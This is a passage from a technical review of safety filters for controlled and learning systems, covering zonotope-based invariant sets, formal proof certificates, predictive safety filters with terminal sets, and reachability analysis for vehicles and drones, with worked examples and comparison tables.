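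The algorithm starts from a set computed for the linearised system and keeps the directions of its generators fixed, because optimising everything at once would be a nonconvex problem, in which a solver can get stuck at a poor solution. Only the generators' lengths and the controller's actions remain unknown, and the linear part of the containment test is linear in them. The remaining part, the linearisation error, grows with the size of the set.

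An example with one state variable shows the effect. Let s′ = 1.5s + a + 0.1s² + w, with actions between −1 and 1, disturbances between −0.1 and 0.1, and X = [−3, 3]. The candidate is the interval from −r to r. At its upper end the controller applies a = −1, at its lower end a = +1, and in between it interpolates. Without the squared term, the interval is invariant if 1.5r − 1 + 0.1 ≤ r, so r can be as large as 1.8. The squared term adds an error of up to 0.1r², and the condition becomes

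1.5r − 1 + 0.1r² + 0.1 ≤ r,

which allows r to be at most about 1.405. An engineer who relied on the linear model alone would have used a set that is not invariant.

This condition is convex, so a single optimisation is enough. With more variables, the error contains products of the unknown lengths, and the bound on the curvature also changes with the set. Schäfer and colleagues replace the error with a convex estimate that is exact for the previous candidate, apart from the approximation introduced by their bounding box. They solve the resulting convex problem to find a larger set nearby, update the estimate and repeat. The previous candidate always satisfies the new problem's conditions, so the volume never shrinks. They stop when the volume is barely growing.

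The algorithm uses five generators per state variable, so the exact formula for the candidate's volume would have about 5 × 10²⁰ terms for 20 variables. For larger systems, the algorithm therefore maximises the volume of a simpler zonotope inside the candidate.

The search uses estimates of the reachable sets that may not fully enclose them, so a final step computes guaranteed enclosures and checks the conditions. If the check fails, the algorithm makes its estimates more cautious and tries again, though it may not succeed. It found and verified a set for 12 of 13 test systems. The exception was the pendubot, a two-link arm with one motor.

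Run times grew moderately with system size. On the laptop, systems with two variables took 3 to 8 seconds. The largest system, a chain of ten masses joined by nonlinear springs and dampers, has 20 state variables and took about two minutes. These times exclude converting each problem into the solver's format. Each mass in the chain has its own actuator, which makes the chain easier to control than a pendubot of the same size would be.

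### How much of the safe region is lost

A verified set can still be much smaller than necessary. In the example with one variable, the term 0.1s² is never negative, so it only pushes the state upwards, which makes the upper end harder to hold and the lower end easier. The linearised method treats the term as an error in both directions around a fixed centre. If the method keeps the squared term and lets the centre move, it can obtain the interval from −3 to 1.405, which is 57% longer.

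*Computing Robust Control Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Systems Using Polynomial Controller Synthesis* (Schäfer and Althoff, 2024) makes both changes. Its framework also allows controllers that are polynomials in λ, but the paper uses linear ones for a fair comparison. The gains in the table therefore come from the better treatment of the dynamics and the movable centre, and how much polynomial controllers would add remains open. The last column gives the average growth in each direction, calculated as the n-th root of the volume ratio for n state variables.

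| System | State variables | Run time of the linearised method (Schäfer and colleagues) | Volume of the new set relative to the linearised one (Schäfer and Althoff) | Average growth per direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 2 | 3.2 s | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Cart | 2 | 3.9 s | 2.30 | 1.52 |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 63.2 s | 7.33 | 1.65 |
| Pendubot | 4 | not verified | 125.9 | 3.35 |
| Robot arm | 4 | 82.5 s | 2.4 | 1.24 |
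| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 46.7 s | 6.5 | 1.37 |
| Chain of five masses | 10 | 61.4 s | 1,009 | 2.00 |
| Chain of ten masses | 20 | 124.2 s | not tested | not tested |

Volume exaggerates differences between sets in high dimensions, since a set twice as wide in each of ten directions has 1,024 times the volume. For chains of two to five masses, the volume ratio rises from 26 to 1,009, while the average growth per direction stays between 2.0 and 2.3. Doubling a set's average width is still a large gain for an agent confined to it. For the pendubot, the 2024 comparison includes verified sets from both methods. For the cart, moving the centre accounts for only 7% of the volume, so most of the improvement comes from the polynomial treatment of the dynamics.

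The new method's larger sets take longer to compute. For the chain of five masses, each optimisation took 128.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.9 seconds for the linearised method. The new method needed four optimisations and the linearised method needed 25, so total solver time was about nine minutes for the new method and less than one minute for the linearised method. Schäfer and Althoff tested no system with more than ten state variables.

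Neither method shows how close its result is to the maximal set. Brown and colleagues object that maximal sets of nonlinear systems are generally not convex, so a single zonotope can leave out much of the maximal set. Comparisons with other methods give only a rough idea of how close the results are. On an unstable system with two variables, the linearised method's set was 14% larger than an invariant ellipsoid from earlier work. For the jet engine, Schäfer and colleagues found that their set was smaller than one from an older method based on polytopes, which are sets with flat faces. In the 2024 comparison, both zonotope methods produced larger sets than that older method.

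### Linear systems and finite guarantees

Linear systems have no linearisation error. Gruber and Althoff begin with a stabilising controller that sets the action to a fixed matrix times the state. For each time step, they compute the set of states the system can reach from X under this controller, and the set it can reach from the origin through disturbances alone. The influence of the starting state fades, so the two sequences of sets approach each other. When they nearly coincide after k steps, the algorithm encloses the states reached from X in a zonotope T. If T lies inside X, a system that starts in T must be back in T after k steps. It may leave T in between, so the algorithm also checks that it satisfies all constraints during those steps.

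T is usually small, so the next step is to solve a convex program for a larger zonotope of states from which a controller can steer the system into T. Gruber and Althoff tested this on three vehicles following a leader, a system with nine state variables in which the leader's acceleration is the disturbance. Computing T took one second, and computing the larger set took less than 30 seconds. The one-step test from the previous section does not apply directly to these sets, because the system only has to return after several steps.

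Vinod, Weiss and Di Cairano (2024) handle far larger linear systems in *Projection-Free Computation of Robust Controllable Sets with Constrained Zonotopes*, but they compute a different kind of set. A T-step controllable set contains the states from which a controller can respect the constraints for T steps and end in a chosen goal set, whatever the disturbance. Unlike an invariant set, which guarantees safety forever, it guarantees nothing after step T unless the system can stay safe from the goal set onwards. If the goal set is robust control invariant, a controller can keep the system safe forever from any state in the controllable set, and the recursion becomes the outward method described above.

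The computation works backwards from the goal set. Each step first shrinks the current set to leave room for every disturbance, then enlarges it by what the actions can achieve. It then traces the result back through the dynamics and keeps the part inside the constraints. Some of these operations take a great deal of computation with ordinary polytopes. Vinod and colleagues instead use constrained zonotopes, which are zonotopes whose coefficients must also satisfy linear equations. They can represent any bounded polytope, and they allow every operation except the shrinking to be done exactly with little computation. For the shrinking, Vinod and colleagues derived a formula that gives a slightly smaller set than the exact one and needs only least-squares calculations when the disturbance set is a zonotope or an ellipsoid.

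For a linear chain of 50 masses, which has 100 state variables, the method computed a 20-step set in 12.52 seconds and a 40-step set in about two minutes. An earlier approximate method took almost 11 minutes for 40 variables, and exact computation with polytopes had numerical problems beyond 14 variables. In two tests on a system with two variables, the approximation covered 97% and 77% of the exact set's area.

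The benchmark is easier than its 100 dimensions suggest. The disturbance is at most a thousandth of the largest action, so the shrinking step removes little. The goal set is X itself, so the result approximates K₂₀ from the classical iteration. This guarantees safety for two seconds, or 20 steps of 0.1 seconds.

For some tasks, a guarantee over a finite time is enough. Vinod and colleagues planned a spacecraft's approach to a future station near the Moon so that, if the main thrusters failed, the craft could use its weaker ones to keep clear of the station for six hours. The plan needed 385 controllable sets in six dimensions, which took 7.53 seconds in total to compute.

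### From a numerical result to a formal proof

All these programs calculate with rounded numbers, and their code is long and heavily optimised. A rounding error or a programming mistake could make a set look invariant when it is not, and the induction behind the safety filter would then fail. Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) address both risks in *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* by using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with digital control. KeYmaera X checks every step of a proof and verifies the result independently of the program that found the set, so that program no longer has to be trusted.

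Hellwig and colleagues first proved within the prover's logic that the invariance conditions imply safety for any number of steps. For a particular system, they take the zonotope from the method of Schäfer and colleagues and convert its rounded numbers into exact fractions. They then enclose the system's motion during one control interval using a polynomial with lower and upper error bounds, which the prover verifies. They must still prove that the resulting reachable set lies in I and that the motion during the interval stays in X.

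The prover's general procedure for arithmetic is too slow for containment, so an ordinary solver finds the matrix Γ and the vector ω from the previous section, and the prover only checks them. The condition G = G_I Γ must hold exactly, but the solver's results contain rounding errors. Hellwig and colleagues therefore allow an error of at most ε, but require the absolute values in each row of Γ and ω to sum to at most 1 − ε‖G_I⁺‖. Here G_I⁺ is a matrix with G_I G_I⁺ equal to the identity, and the bars denote its largest row sum of absolute values. Adding G_I⁺(G − G_I Γ) to Γ would remove the error and raise each row sum by at most ε‖G_I⁺‖, so an exact solution within the limit of 1 exists and does not need to be computed.

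Neither demonstration carries out the whole chain yet. Both systems, a point mass pushed by a force and the jet engine, have two state variables. Hellwig and colleagues checked the containment by looking at plots, although their theorem could supply the formal proof. The logical model also has no disturbance term. For the point mass, the proved error bounds grow by about a millionth of a unit per second, while the invariant set was meant to withstand disturbances of up to 0.1 m/s in the position equation and 0.1 m/s² in the velocity equation. A proof for the disturbed system would need much wider bounds, and the reachable set would have to fit inside I with those bounds included.

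## Predicting reachable states over a horizon and ending in a safe terminal set

To compute a control invariant set, a designer has to determine which of the states the system might visit are safe. But at each moment, a filter only has to check whether one action is safe in one state. It can prove that the action is safe by finding a plan that starts with it and leads to a state where the system is easy to keep safe, such as a standstill.

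According to Schoellig and colleagues, a designer who plans online needs only a small, simple terminal set T rather than a large safe set, because the planning enlarges the region that the filter can certify. This moves computation from the design stage to operation, which can make it feasible for large systems. A grid over a drone's twelve state variables would not fit in any computer's memory, but a 20-step plan for a drone with four motors has only 80 numbers, and a plan twice as long has 160. Planning online also lets the filter use what the sensors have just detected, since a new obstacle only changes X in the next planning problem.

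### The check in order

Let the horizon N be the number of steps the filter looks ahead. To test an action a in state s, the filter does the following:

1. It applies a in the model for the first step and encloses all the states the system could then be in.
2. It continues with a backup sequence of N − 1 further actions and encloses the reachable states after each one.
3. It confirms that all N enclosures lie in X.
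4. It confirms that the last enclosure also lies in T.

If every step succeeds, φ(s, a) = 1. If the system could leave X and return between two decisions, the third step must also cover the time between them. The whole check must finish before the next decision, and the next section explains how to compute enclosures that fast.

The backup sequence can come from a fixed policy that the filter simulates or from an optimiser that searches for a good sequence. In both cases, a failed check does not prove that the action is unsafe, because another sequence or a longer horizon might have worked.

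The one-step check from the earlier sections is the special case with N = 1 and T = I. It has no backup sequence and only requires that R(s, a) lie in I. With T = I and a longer horizon, the system may leave I as long as it stays in X and can return within N steps. The longer horizon doesn't help if I is the maximal set, because no state outside it is safe. If I is a zonotope that leaves out many safe states, planning recovers some of them.

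According to Krasowski and colleagues, the filter doesn't need T if the horizon reaches the end of the episode, where the last state only has to lie in X. Suppose the vehicle is 10 m from the wall, moving at 8 m/s, and the episode ends in one second. Coasting for both remaining steps leaves it 2 m away, still at 8 m/s, and the check passes. On a real road, the vehicle would then hit the wall at almost 7 m/s even under full braking. A designer can therefore drop T only if the danger ends with the episode, as it does when a simulator resets.

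### Why a finite plan is enough

The proof needs a terminal controller κ that keeps the system in T, which lies inside X. In symbols, R(s, κ(s)) ⊆ T for every s in T.

Suppose the filter has certified a plan a₀, a₁, …, a_{N−1} with enclosures R₁, …, R_N, and the system executes a₀. The new state lies in R₁. Removing a₀ and adding the terminal controller κ at the end gives the plan a₁, …, a_{N−1}, κ. Applying a₁ takes the system into R₂, because R₂ contains every state that a₁ can reach from R₁. The same reasoning applies up to R_N. Since R_N lies in T, the terminal controller keeps the system in T for the added step. The shifted plan therefore satisfies every condition, and a₁ is a safe action. By induction, a system that starts with a certified plan has one at every later step, so it can stay in X forever.

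The last entry of the shifted plan is a controller rather than a fixed action, because disturbances may have taken the system to any state in R_N, and the right action can depend on that state.

If a new check fails, the filter executes the next action of the last certified plan and tests the agent's new proposal at the following step. If the checks keep failing, the system follows that plan into T, where the terminal controller takes over. The same fallback keeps the system safe if the optimiser runs out of time.

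The old plan remains valid only while the model, the disturbance bounds and X stay the same. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) describes a planner for a robot that balances on a ball and moves among obstacles whose future positions it must predict. If the solver does not converge, the planner keeps its previous plan. That plan met the constraints under the earlier prediction but may not meet them under the new one, so the guarantee is weaker than in the proof.

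### The vehicle with standstill as its terminal set

A stopped vehicle stays where it is, so T can be the set of states with v = 0 and d ≥ 0. Suppose again that the vehicle is 10 m from the line in front of the wall and moving at 8 m/s, with no disturbance. The backup sequence is full braking at 4 m/s². The table compares two proposals for the first step.

| Step | Braking at 2 m/s², then fully | Coasting, then braking fully |
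|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 m, 8 m/s | 10 m, 8 m/s |
| 1 | 6.25 m, 7 m/s | 6 m, 8 m/s |
| 2 | 3.25 m, 5 m/s | 2.5 m, 6 m/s |
| 3 | 1.25 m, 3 m/s | 0 m, 4 m/s |
| 4 | 0.25 m, 1 m/s | collision |
| 5 | 0.125 m, standstill | |

Coasting fails at any horizon, because the vehicle would reach the line at 4 m/s even with full braking afterwards. Braking at 2 m/s² passes with a horizon of 5. With a horizon of 4, the plan ends at 0.25 m with the vehicle still moving at 1 m/s. This state is not in T, so the filter wrongly rejects a safe action.

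With a horizon of 5, the filter accepts every acceleration from −4 to about −1.88 m/s², the same range that the maximal control invariant set allowed, even though T is only a line in the plane of distances and speeds. With a horizon of 4, the filter accepts only full braking, and with a horizon of 3, it accepts no acceleration.

A short horizon restricts the vehicle even on an empty road. Full braking slows the vehicle by 2 m/s per step, and N − 1 steps remain after the proposed action, so the filter never lets the vehicle accelerate beyond 2(N − 1) m/s. This limit is 6 m/s for a horizon of 4 steps and 8 m/s for 5 steps. Reaching 30 m/s requires a horizon of 16 steps, or 8 seconds.

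Disturbances further lengthen the required horizon. If a disturbance can reduce full braking to 3.5 m/s², stopping from 8 m/s takes five steps in the worst case, so a horizon of 4 certifies no action at that speed. A horizon of 5 again gives the same range as the maximal robust set, from −4 to about −3.18 m/s².

### Choosing the terminal set

For many machines, the terminal set T follows from how they come to rest, as when a vehicle stops or a pendulum hangs. Otherwise, a designer can build T around a steady state, such as a pole balanced upright. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) describes a way to do this. The designer linearises the model at the steady state, then uses convex optimisation to find a linear controller and the largest ellipsoid that this controller keeps invariant within the actuator limits. Next, the designer runs a second optimisation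 on the full nonlinear model to search for a state in the ellipsoid that the controller would take outside it. If the search finds one, the designer shrinks the ellipsoid and repeats the test.

This second optimisation is nonconvex, so a solver can miss the worst state. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest running the solver from many random starting points, which finds the worst state with high probability but does not prove that the state found is the worst.

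The system s′ = 1.5s + a + 0.1s² from the previous section, here without disturbance, shows how a longer horizon makes up for a small T. The controller a = −1.5s cancels the linear term. Since a must lie between −1 and 1, it works for s between −0.67 and 0.67, and this interval can serve as T. The largest s from which the filter can certify an action grows with the horizon:

| Horizon | Largest certified s |
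|---|---|
| 0 (T alone) | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 1.48 |
| no limit | 1.53 |

The first step adds 0.37, while the fourth and fifth together add 0.10. The states in each row are those from which some plan reaches T in that many steps, so the horizon check accepts the same sets of states that the outward method in the previous section produces. It doesn't need to represent these sets because it only tests the current state. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) makes the same connection and describes the filter as implicitly defining an invariant set.

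T can also grow during training. In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) add the reachable sets along each certified plan to T after every episode. This is valid because following the plan leads from those states into the old T. The union of all these sets has no simple formula that an optimiser could use, so in practice they use a convex approximation and give up the proof for this part.

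Some systems have no convenient terminal set. A quadruped robot cannot stop in mid-stride, and in *Shield-Loco*, Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026) consider it exceedingly hard to describe a set of recoverable states for walking in general. Their filter searches for safer footholds and penalizes collisions heavily, but it uses no terminal set and gives no hard guarantee. In simulation, the robot still touched obstacles in about 30 time steps per episode. In navigation, T depends on the obstacles. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) warns that a terminal set computed offline for one environment may not be valid in another, so the robot has to construct T as it moves.

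### The predictive safety filter

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, combine the check and the correction of the action in one optimisation problem. Their predictive safety filter adapts model predictive control, a method that plans several steps ahead, executes the first action and then plans again. An ordinary predictive controller looks for the plan that performs the task best. The safety filter looks for the plan whose first action is closest to the agent's proposal a:

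minimise ‖a₀ − a‖ over the actions a₀, …, a_{N−1}

The plan must start at the current state and follow the model. Every planned state must lie in X, every action must respect the actuator limits, and the final state must lie in T. In the simplest version, the plan must also stay where the model is known to be exact. If such a plan can start with the agent's action, the minimum is zero and the filter leaves the action unchanged. Otherwise, the filter executes a₀, so this is a form of action projection.

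This filter requires less of the terminal set than the proof above does. The terminal controller must keep the system in X forever, but the system may leave T. The shifted plan may then no longer end in T, so the problem with horizon N can become infeasible, meaning that no plan satisfies all its constraints. When that happens, the filter shortens the horizon, planning over N − 1 steps one step after the last success, then over N − 2, and so on. A solution always exists because the rest of the old plan still leads to T. The filter solves the problem again at each step, so it can still choose the safe action closest to the agent's proposal. After N steps without success at the full horizon, the terminal controller takes over.

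If the model is inexact, the real system drifts away from the plan. The filter could enclose all the states it might reach, but Wabersich and Zeilinger plan a single trajectory with the best available model and keep it further from the limits at each step. Write X as the states with As ≤ 1, where each row of A describes one limit. The planned state after i steps must satisfy

As_i ≤ 1 − ε_i, with ε₀ = 0 and ε_{i+1} = ε_i + ερ^{i/2}.

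The designer chooses ε. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly a controller could bring the system back to a planned trajectory. Under that controller, a measure of the squared deviation would shrink at each step to at most ρ times its previous value.

The formula leaves enough margin for the shifted plan. After one step, model error has pushed the system slightly off the plan. If a controller then steers it back, the deviation i steps later is at most proportional to ρ^{i/2}. For a small enough model error, this deviation uses up at most ερ^{i/2} of the margin. The old plan kept a margin of ε_{i+1} at that time, and the new plan needs only ε_i, which is smaller by exactly ερ^{i/2}. The filter doesn't have to compute this controller, because the proof only requires that one exists.

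Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that for every ε, the filter can tolerate some sufficiently small model error. If the first problem has a solution, the system then satisfies all constraints at all times with at least the probability that the bound on the model error holds, so a hard guarantee requires a bound that is certain to hold.

They tested the filter on a simulated pendulum, which an agent had to learn to swing from hanging (0°) to upright (180°) without going below −60° or above 185°. The motor was too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the agent had to swing it backwards first. The agent knew little about the dynamics at the start and updated its model after each 3.5-second episode. The filter planned 20 steps, or one second, ahead. T contained the states within 30° of hanging and with speeds of at most 30° per second, and the terminal controller switched the motor off. T is not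 invariant, because a pendulum released from 30° soon swings faster than 30° per second, though it stays well above −60°.

After eight episodes, or about half a minute, the pendulum reached the upright position without breaking a limit. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learning method violated the constraints.

The learning task was easy because the policy had only one adjustable number, the time at which the motor changes direction. Wabersich and Zeilinger also chose ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02 by trying values in simulation, so the theorem does not strictly cover the experiment. With these values, the margin at step 20 is 38%, which shrinks T from 30° to about 18.6° on either side. When the model is uncertain, a longer horizon shrinks the terminal set further, and at 58 steps the margin would exceed 100% and leave no terminal set.

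Frauenknecht and colleagues calculate the reachable sets explicitly. They train several neural networks to predict the system and enclose its possible states in ellipsoids around the plan. If the networks' predictions differ for a state and action, there was too little training data there, and the filter excludes that combination. In a test on a cart with a pole, the ellipsoids contained the states reached in 100,000 simulated runs.

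They then trained agents on three simulated systems, including a drone with twelve state variables. The agents had fewer constraint violations than with an earlier filter based on neural networks, and similar task performance. For these runs, they simplified the sets and softened the constraints, which broke the formal guarantee. The drone experiment shows that planning can handle systems with far too many state variables for a grid, though not yet with a formal guarantee.

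### Recovery after a violation

An unexpectedly large disturbance can push the system into a state from which no safe plan exists. The old plan can't be relied on either, because its safety proof holds only for smaller disturbances. A basic predictive safety filter provides no action in this situation.

A common remedy is to let the plan break constraints by an amount called slack and penalise the slack heavily. Schoellig and colleagues note that for convex problems, a large enough penalty leaves the solution unchanged whenever the constraints can be met. *Safe-Ballbot* uses slack in this way and reports how often the planner needed it. Slack ensures that the problem has a solution, but it doesn't ensure that the system returns to safety. Shifting the old plan by one step can leave the total slack the same, so the violation may continue indefinitely.

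In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger solve this with limits that become stricter along the plan. Let X be the states with c(s) ≤ 0. The planned state after i steps must satisfy

c(s_i) ≤ −Δ_i + ξ_i,

where ξ_i ≥ 0 is the slack and the margins Δ_i start at zero and grow with i. When the plan shifts, each state moves one step earlier, where the limit is less strict, so it needs less slack than before. If the plan ends outside T, a control barrier function for T ensures that the distance to T shrinks as well.

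Let h(s) be the smallest total slack of any plan from s, with extra weight on the slack at the end. If h(s) = 0, a plan without violations exists. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that h is a control barrier function, with the convention that smaller values are safer. At each step, the filter finds the least possible slack, then chooses the action closest to the agent's proposal that needs no more than that. As a result, h falls until the system is back in the safe set or arbitrarily close to it. The proof requires that h starts below a known threshold and that no further disturbance occurs. *A multiobjective approach to robust predictive control barrier functions for discrete-time systems* (2025) extends the method to systems with disturbances.

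In simulation, Wabersich and Zeilinger started a car outside its permitted corridor, which extended 2 m to either side of a centre line. The filter planned 2.5 seconds ahead and returned the car to the safe set from every extreme starting point they tried.

Whether recovery helps depends on the constraint. A car that has left its lane can drive back, but the vehicle 5 m from the wall at 8 m/s cannot undo a crash. Its best plan can only reduce the impact speed.

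### The cost of solving a problem at every step

If the dynamics are linear and X and T have flat faces, the problem is a quadratic program, as it was for the one-step projection. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this version in full. With nonlinear dynamics the problem is nonconvex, so a solver may return a plan that is not the closest to the agent's proposal, or find no plan although one exists. These failures reduce performance but not safety if there is a stored plan to fall back on.

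Solving time grows with the horizon. For a robot arm in *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), the median rose from 5.7 to 39 milliseconds as the horizon grew from 5 to 60 steps. Generating a plan with a neural network and testing it took only 0.25 to 0.69 milliseconds, so most of the solving time is spent searching for a plan.

Accounting for disturbances can make the search much slower. *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (2023) tests a robust predictive controller that optimises the plan together with the feedback that corrects deviations from it. The controller took 5.2 seconds on average and 42 seconds in the worst case. It was slowest when no safe plan existed, because the solver took a long time to detect this. A filter this slow on a fast-moving machine would mostly follow old plans, leaving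 the agent little control.

Shirwatkar and colleagues handle slow planning on a quadruped by running the filter less often than the walking policy. The filter plans five footsteps ahead about three times per second, while the policy runs 50 times per second and follows the latest footholds.

The horizon must be long enough for the task, even if the solver is fast. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, simulated a car looking for a parking space. One of their filters followed only the route that the policy rated most likely. In 50 scenarios with an open layout, this filter stalled when it planned one second ahead but always reached a parking space when it planned two seconds ahead.

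A better objective made the horizon less important. Jun and Joa's own filter considers four possible routes at once and succeeded in 98 of 100 scenarios with the short horizon and 99 with the long one. The filter has no terminal set, but the simulated car can stop from 3 m/s within one 0.1-second step, so a safe stop is always available. A real car with ordinary brakes would need a terminal set.

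The basic objective also leads to late, abrupt corrections because it compares only the first action with the agent's proposal. The agent can therefore head for the limit at full speed until the last safe moment. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) describes a filter that also penalises corrections needed later in the plan. The filter intervened earlier and more often, but the median size of the largest correction fell by up to 52%. Counting 2, 5 or 10 steps in the objective increased solving time by about 7%, 22% and 60% respectively.

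## Computing reachable sets in real time when obstacles and people move

When other vehicles and people are moving, a filter that plans ahead has to enclose everywhere they could be, as well as every state its own system could reach. Both sets grow with the horizon, which limits how far ahead a check is useful.

### Enclosing a nonlinear system step by step

Reachable sets are easy to calculate for linear systems. If the current states form a zonotope with centre c and generators G, the dynamics s′ = As + Ba + w turn it into a zonotope with centre Ac + Ba and generators AG, plus the generators of the disturbance set. Nonlinear dynamics turn the zonotope into a shape that is no longer a zonotope. The standard method replaces the dynamics with a linear approximation around the centre, bounds the approximation error over the current set and treats this error as an extra disturbance. The result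 is again a zonotope, and the next step starts from it.

Take the earlier example s′ = 1.5s + a + 0.1s² + w, with w between −0.1 and 0.1. Let the current set be an interval with centre c and radius r. A state c + e in this interval leads to

s′ = (1.5c + a + 0.1c²) + (1.5 + 0.2c)e + 0.1e² + w.

The first two terms are the linear approximation. The error 0.1e² lies between 0 and 0.1r², so we shift the enclosure's centre by 0.05r² and add the same amount to its radius. The new radius is (1.5 + 0.2c)r + 0.05r² + 0.1.

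The table shows the radius for a system that starts exactly at s = 0. In the first row, the action is always 0. In the second, a controller measures the state at each step and applies a = −s.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant action | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 1.38 | 2.29 | 3.88 |
| Feedback | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With the constant action, the enclosure after seven steps runs from −3.33 to 4.42 and no longer fits in X = [−3, 3]. The true reachable set runs from −2.44 to 4.42, so most of the growth is real and comes from the system, which increases each deviation by about half at every step. The rest comes from the linearisation error, which grows with the square of the radius and adds 0.0005 to the radius in the second step and 0.26 in the seventh.

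Feedback reduces the amplification factor from about 1.5 to 0.5, so the set stops growing. A filter can therefore look much further ahead if its plan includes a controller that corrects deviations. In this example, the corrections need up to 0.2 of the available action in either direction, which leaves 0.8 for the plan itself.

Real machines move continuously, so the algorithm has to bound the error over all the states the system passes through during a step. Those states and the error depend on each other, so the algorithm guesses an error bound, computes the resulting set and calculates the error over it. If the error exceeds the guess, the algorithm tries again with a larger one. Each step also adds generators, so the algorithm merges some of them into a slightly larger box to keep the calculation fast.

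Splitting the set into pieces makes the enclosure tighter, because halving the radius cuts the linearisation error to a quarter, but each piece adds computing time.

### Polynomial zonotopes

Zonotopes are convex, so they fit badly around sets that bend. The points (α, α²) with α between −1 and 1 form an arc, and every convex set that contains the arc also contains the area between the arc and the line joining its ends. The positions that a car can reach by steering form a similar arc, so a convex enclosure of them may overlap an obstacle that the car cannot hit.

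A polynomial zonotope can follow the bend because it multiplies its generators by powers and products of the coefficients:

c + Σ (α₁^pᵢ · α₂^qᵢ · …) gᵢ + Σ βⱼhⱼ, with all α and β between −1 and 1.

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) use α coefficients to describe the agent's action and β coefficients to describe disturbances and approximation errors, which the agent cannot choose. They compute a single reachable set covering all available actions. Since the same α appear in the action and in the resulting state, the filter can determine which actions lead to an obstacle.

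For example, suppose a car's sideways position after one second is 3α metres to the left, with an error of up to 0.3 m either way. A post occupies the space from 1 to 1.5 m to the left, with the car's width already added. The car passes on the right of the post if 3α + 0.3 ≤ 1, so α can be at most 0.23. It passes on the left if 3α − 0.3 ≥ 1.5, so α must be at least 0.6. If the agent proposes α = 0.5, the nearest safe action is α = 0.6.

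For a general obstacle, the filter moves each flat face outwards by the largest effect the β can have, using the same sum of absolute values as the containment test for invariant sets. The system avoids the obstacle if it stays beyond at least one of the shifted faces. Choosing between faces, like choosing between left and right, requires integer variables, so finding the nearest safe action is a mixed-integer program, which can take very long to solve in the worst case. Kochdumper and colleagues can speed up the search by replacing the polynomial zonotopes with ordinary ones, which makes the constraints linear but excludes some safe actions.

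### Drones and a small race car

An earlier filter, *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2020), avoids nonlinear dynamics by planning with a simpler model. The agent chooses among smooth trajectories, and a low-level controller makes the robot follow the chosen one. For a drone, the agent chooses a peak velocity. In every plan, the drone reaches that velocity after 1.5 seconds and stops after 3 seconds. The planned position at any given time depends linearly on the chosen velocity, which makes the reachable set easy to calculate. Because the planning model is simplified, the proof also needs a bound on how far the real drone strays from the planned trajectory.

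If the proposed trajectory is unsafe, RTS tries random alternatives until it finds a safe one. Kochdumper and colleagues object that random sampling often misses safe actions when there are many action variables, whereas their optimisation finds the smallest correction. They tested both filters on a simulated drone flying through 100 box-filled tunnels, each 100 m long, using the agent from the RTS experiments. The average correction was 1.22 m/s with RTS and 1.13 m/s with their optimisation, a reduction of about 7%. Both filters changed 5,078 of the agent's 5,760 actions, so the filter determined most of the flight.

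The comparison was one of four tests of their filter:

| System | State variables | Horizon | Average time to find the action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 0.5 s | 4 ms | No violations during training |
| Physical F1TENTH race car | 5 | 2 s | 140 ms | Avoided the obstacle and reached the goal |
| Simulated car in traffic | 4 | 0.8 s | 43 ms | No collisions in 2,000 scenarios |
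| Simulated drone in tunnels | 10 | 3 s | not reported | Changed 88% of actions |

The times are short partly because Kochdumper and colleagues computed reachable sets in advance for whole regions of starting states. During operation, the filter only extracts the part for the current state. The drone in the vertical plane needed 256 sets, the car in traffic 60 and the race car 5. The number of sets grows exponentially with the number of state variables, but some variables don't increase it. A car handles the same way everywhere on a flat road, so one set works for all positions and directions.

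The search was fastest for the drone in the vertical plane because its safe actions formed a convex set, so no integer variables were needed. The average search took 4 milliseconds, and the filter made a new decision every 20 milliseconds. The agent had to follow a path that ran partly through a forbidden region. A second agent that was only penalized for violations broke the limits both during and after training.

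The F1TENTH car is about half a metre long and carries its own computer and a laser scanner. Kochdumper and colleagues trained the agent in simulation without the filter, on maps that resembled the test course. Without the filter, it crashed into an obstacle on the real course. To make the model cover the real car, they had recorded the car's behaviour and chosen error bounds that included every recording. The car's top speed in the test was 0.5 m/s, so it moved up to 7 cm during an average search. A car in city traffic at 14 m/s would move 2 m.

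The filter can account for its own computation time in the safety proof. It reserves a fixed time for the calculation, predicts all states that the system could reach in that time and starts the check from them. If the calculation overruns, the system continues with the last safe plan. A slower computer needs more reserved time, which enlarges the starting set and makes the filter reject more actions.

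### Where other road users could be

Suppose the vehicle from the earlier sections is driving at 8 m/s and is 10 m from a pedestrian crossing. A pedestrian who walks at no more than 2 m/s stands 3 m from the lane and could be in it after 1.5 seconds. The vehicle is 4.5 m long and the crossing is 3 m wide, so the vehicle needs 2.2 seconds to clear the crossing at constant speed. The filter must therefore reject a plan to continue at that speed. If the pedestrian stands 5 m from the lane instead, the lane stays free for at least 2.5 seconds and the vehicle can drive on.

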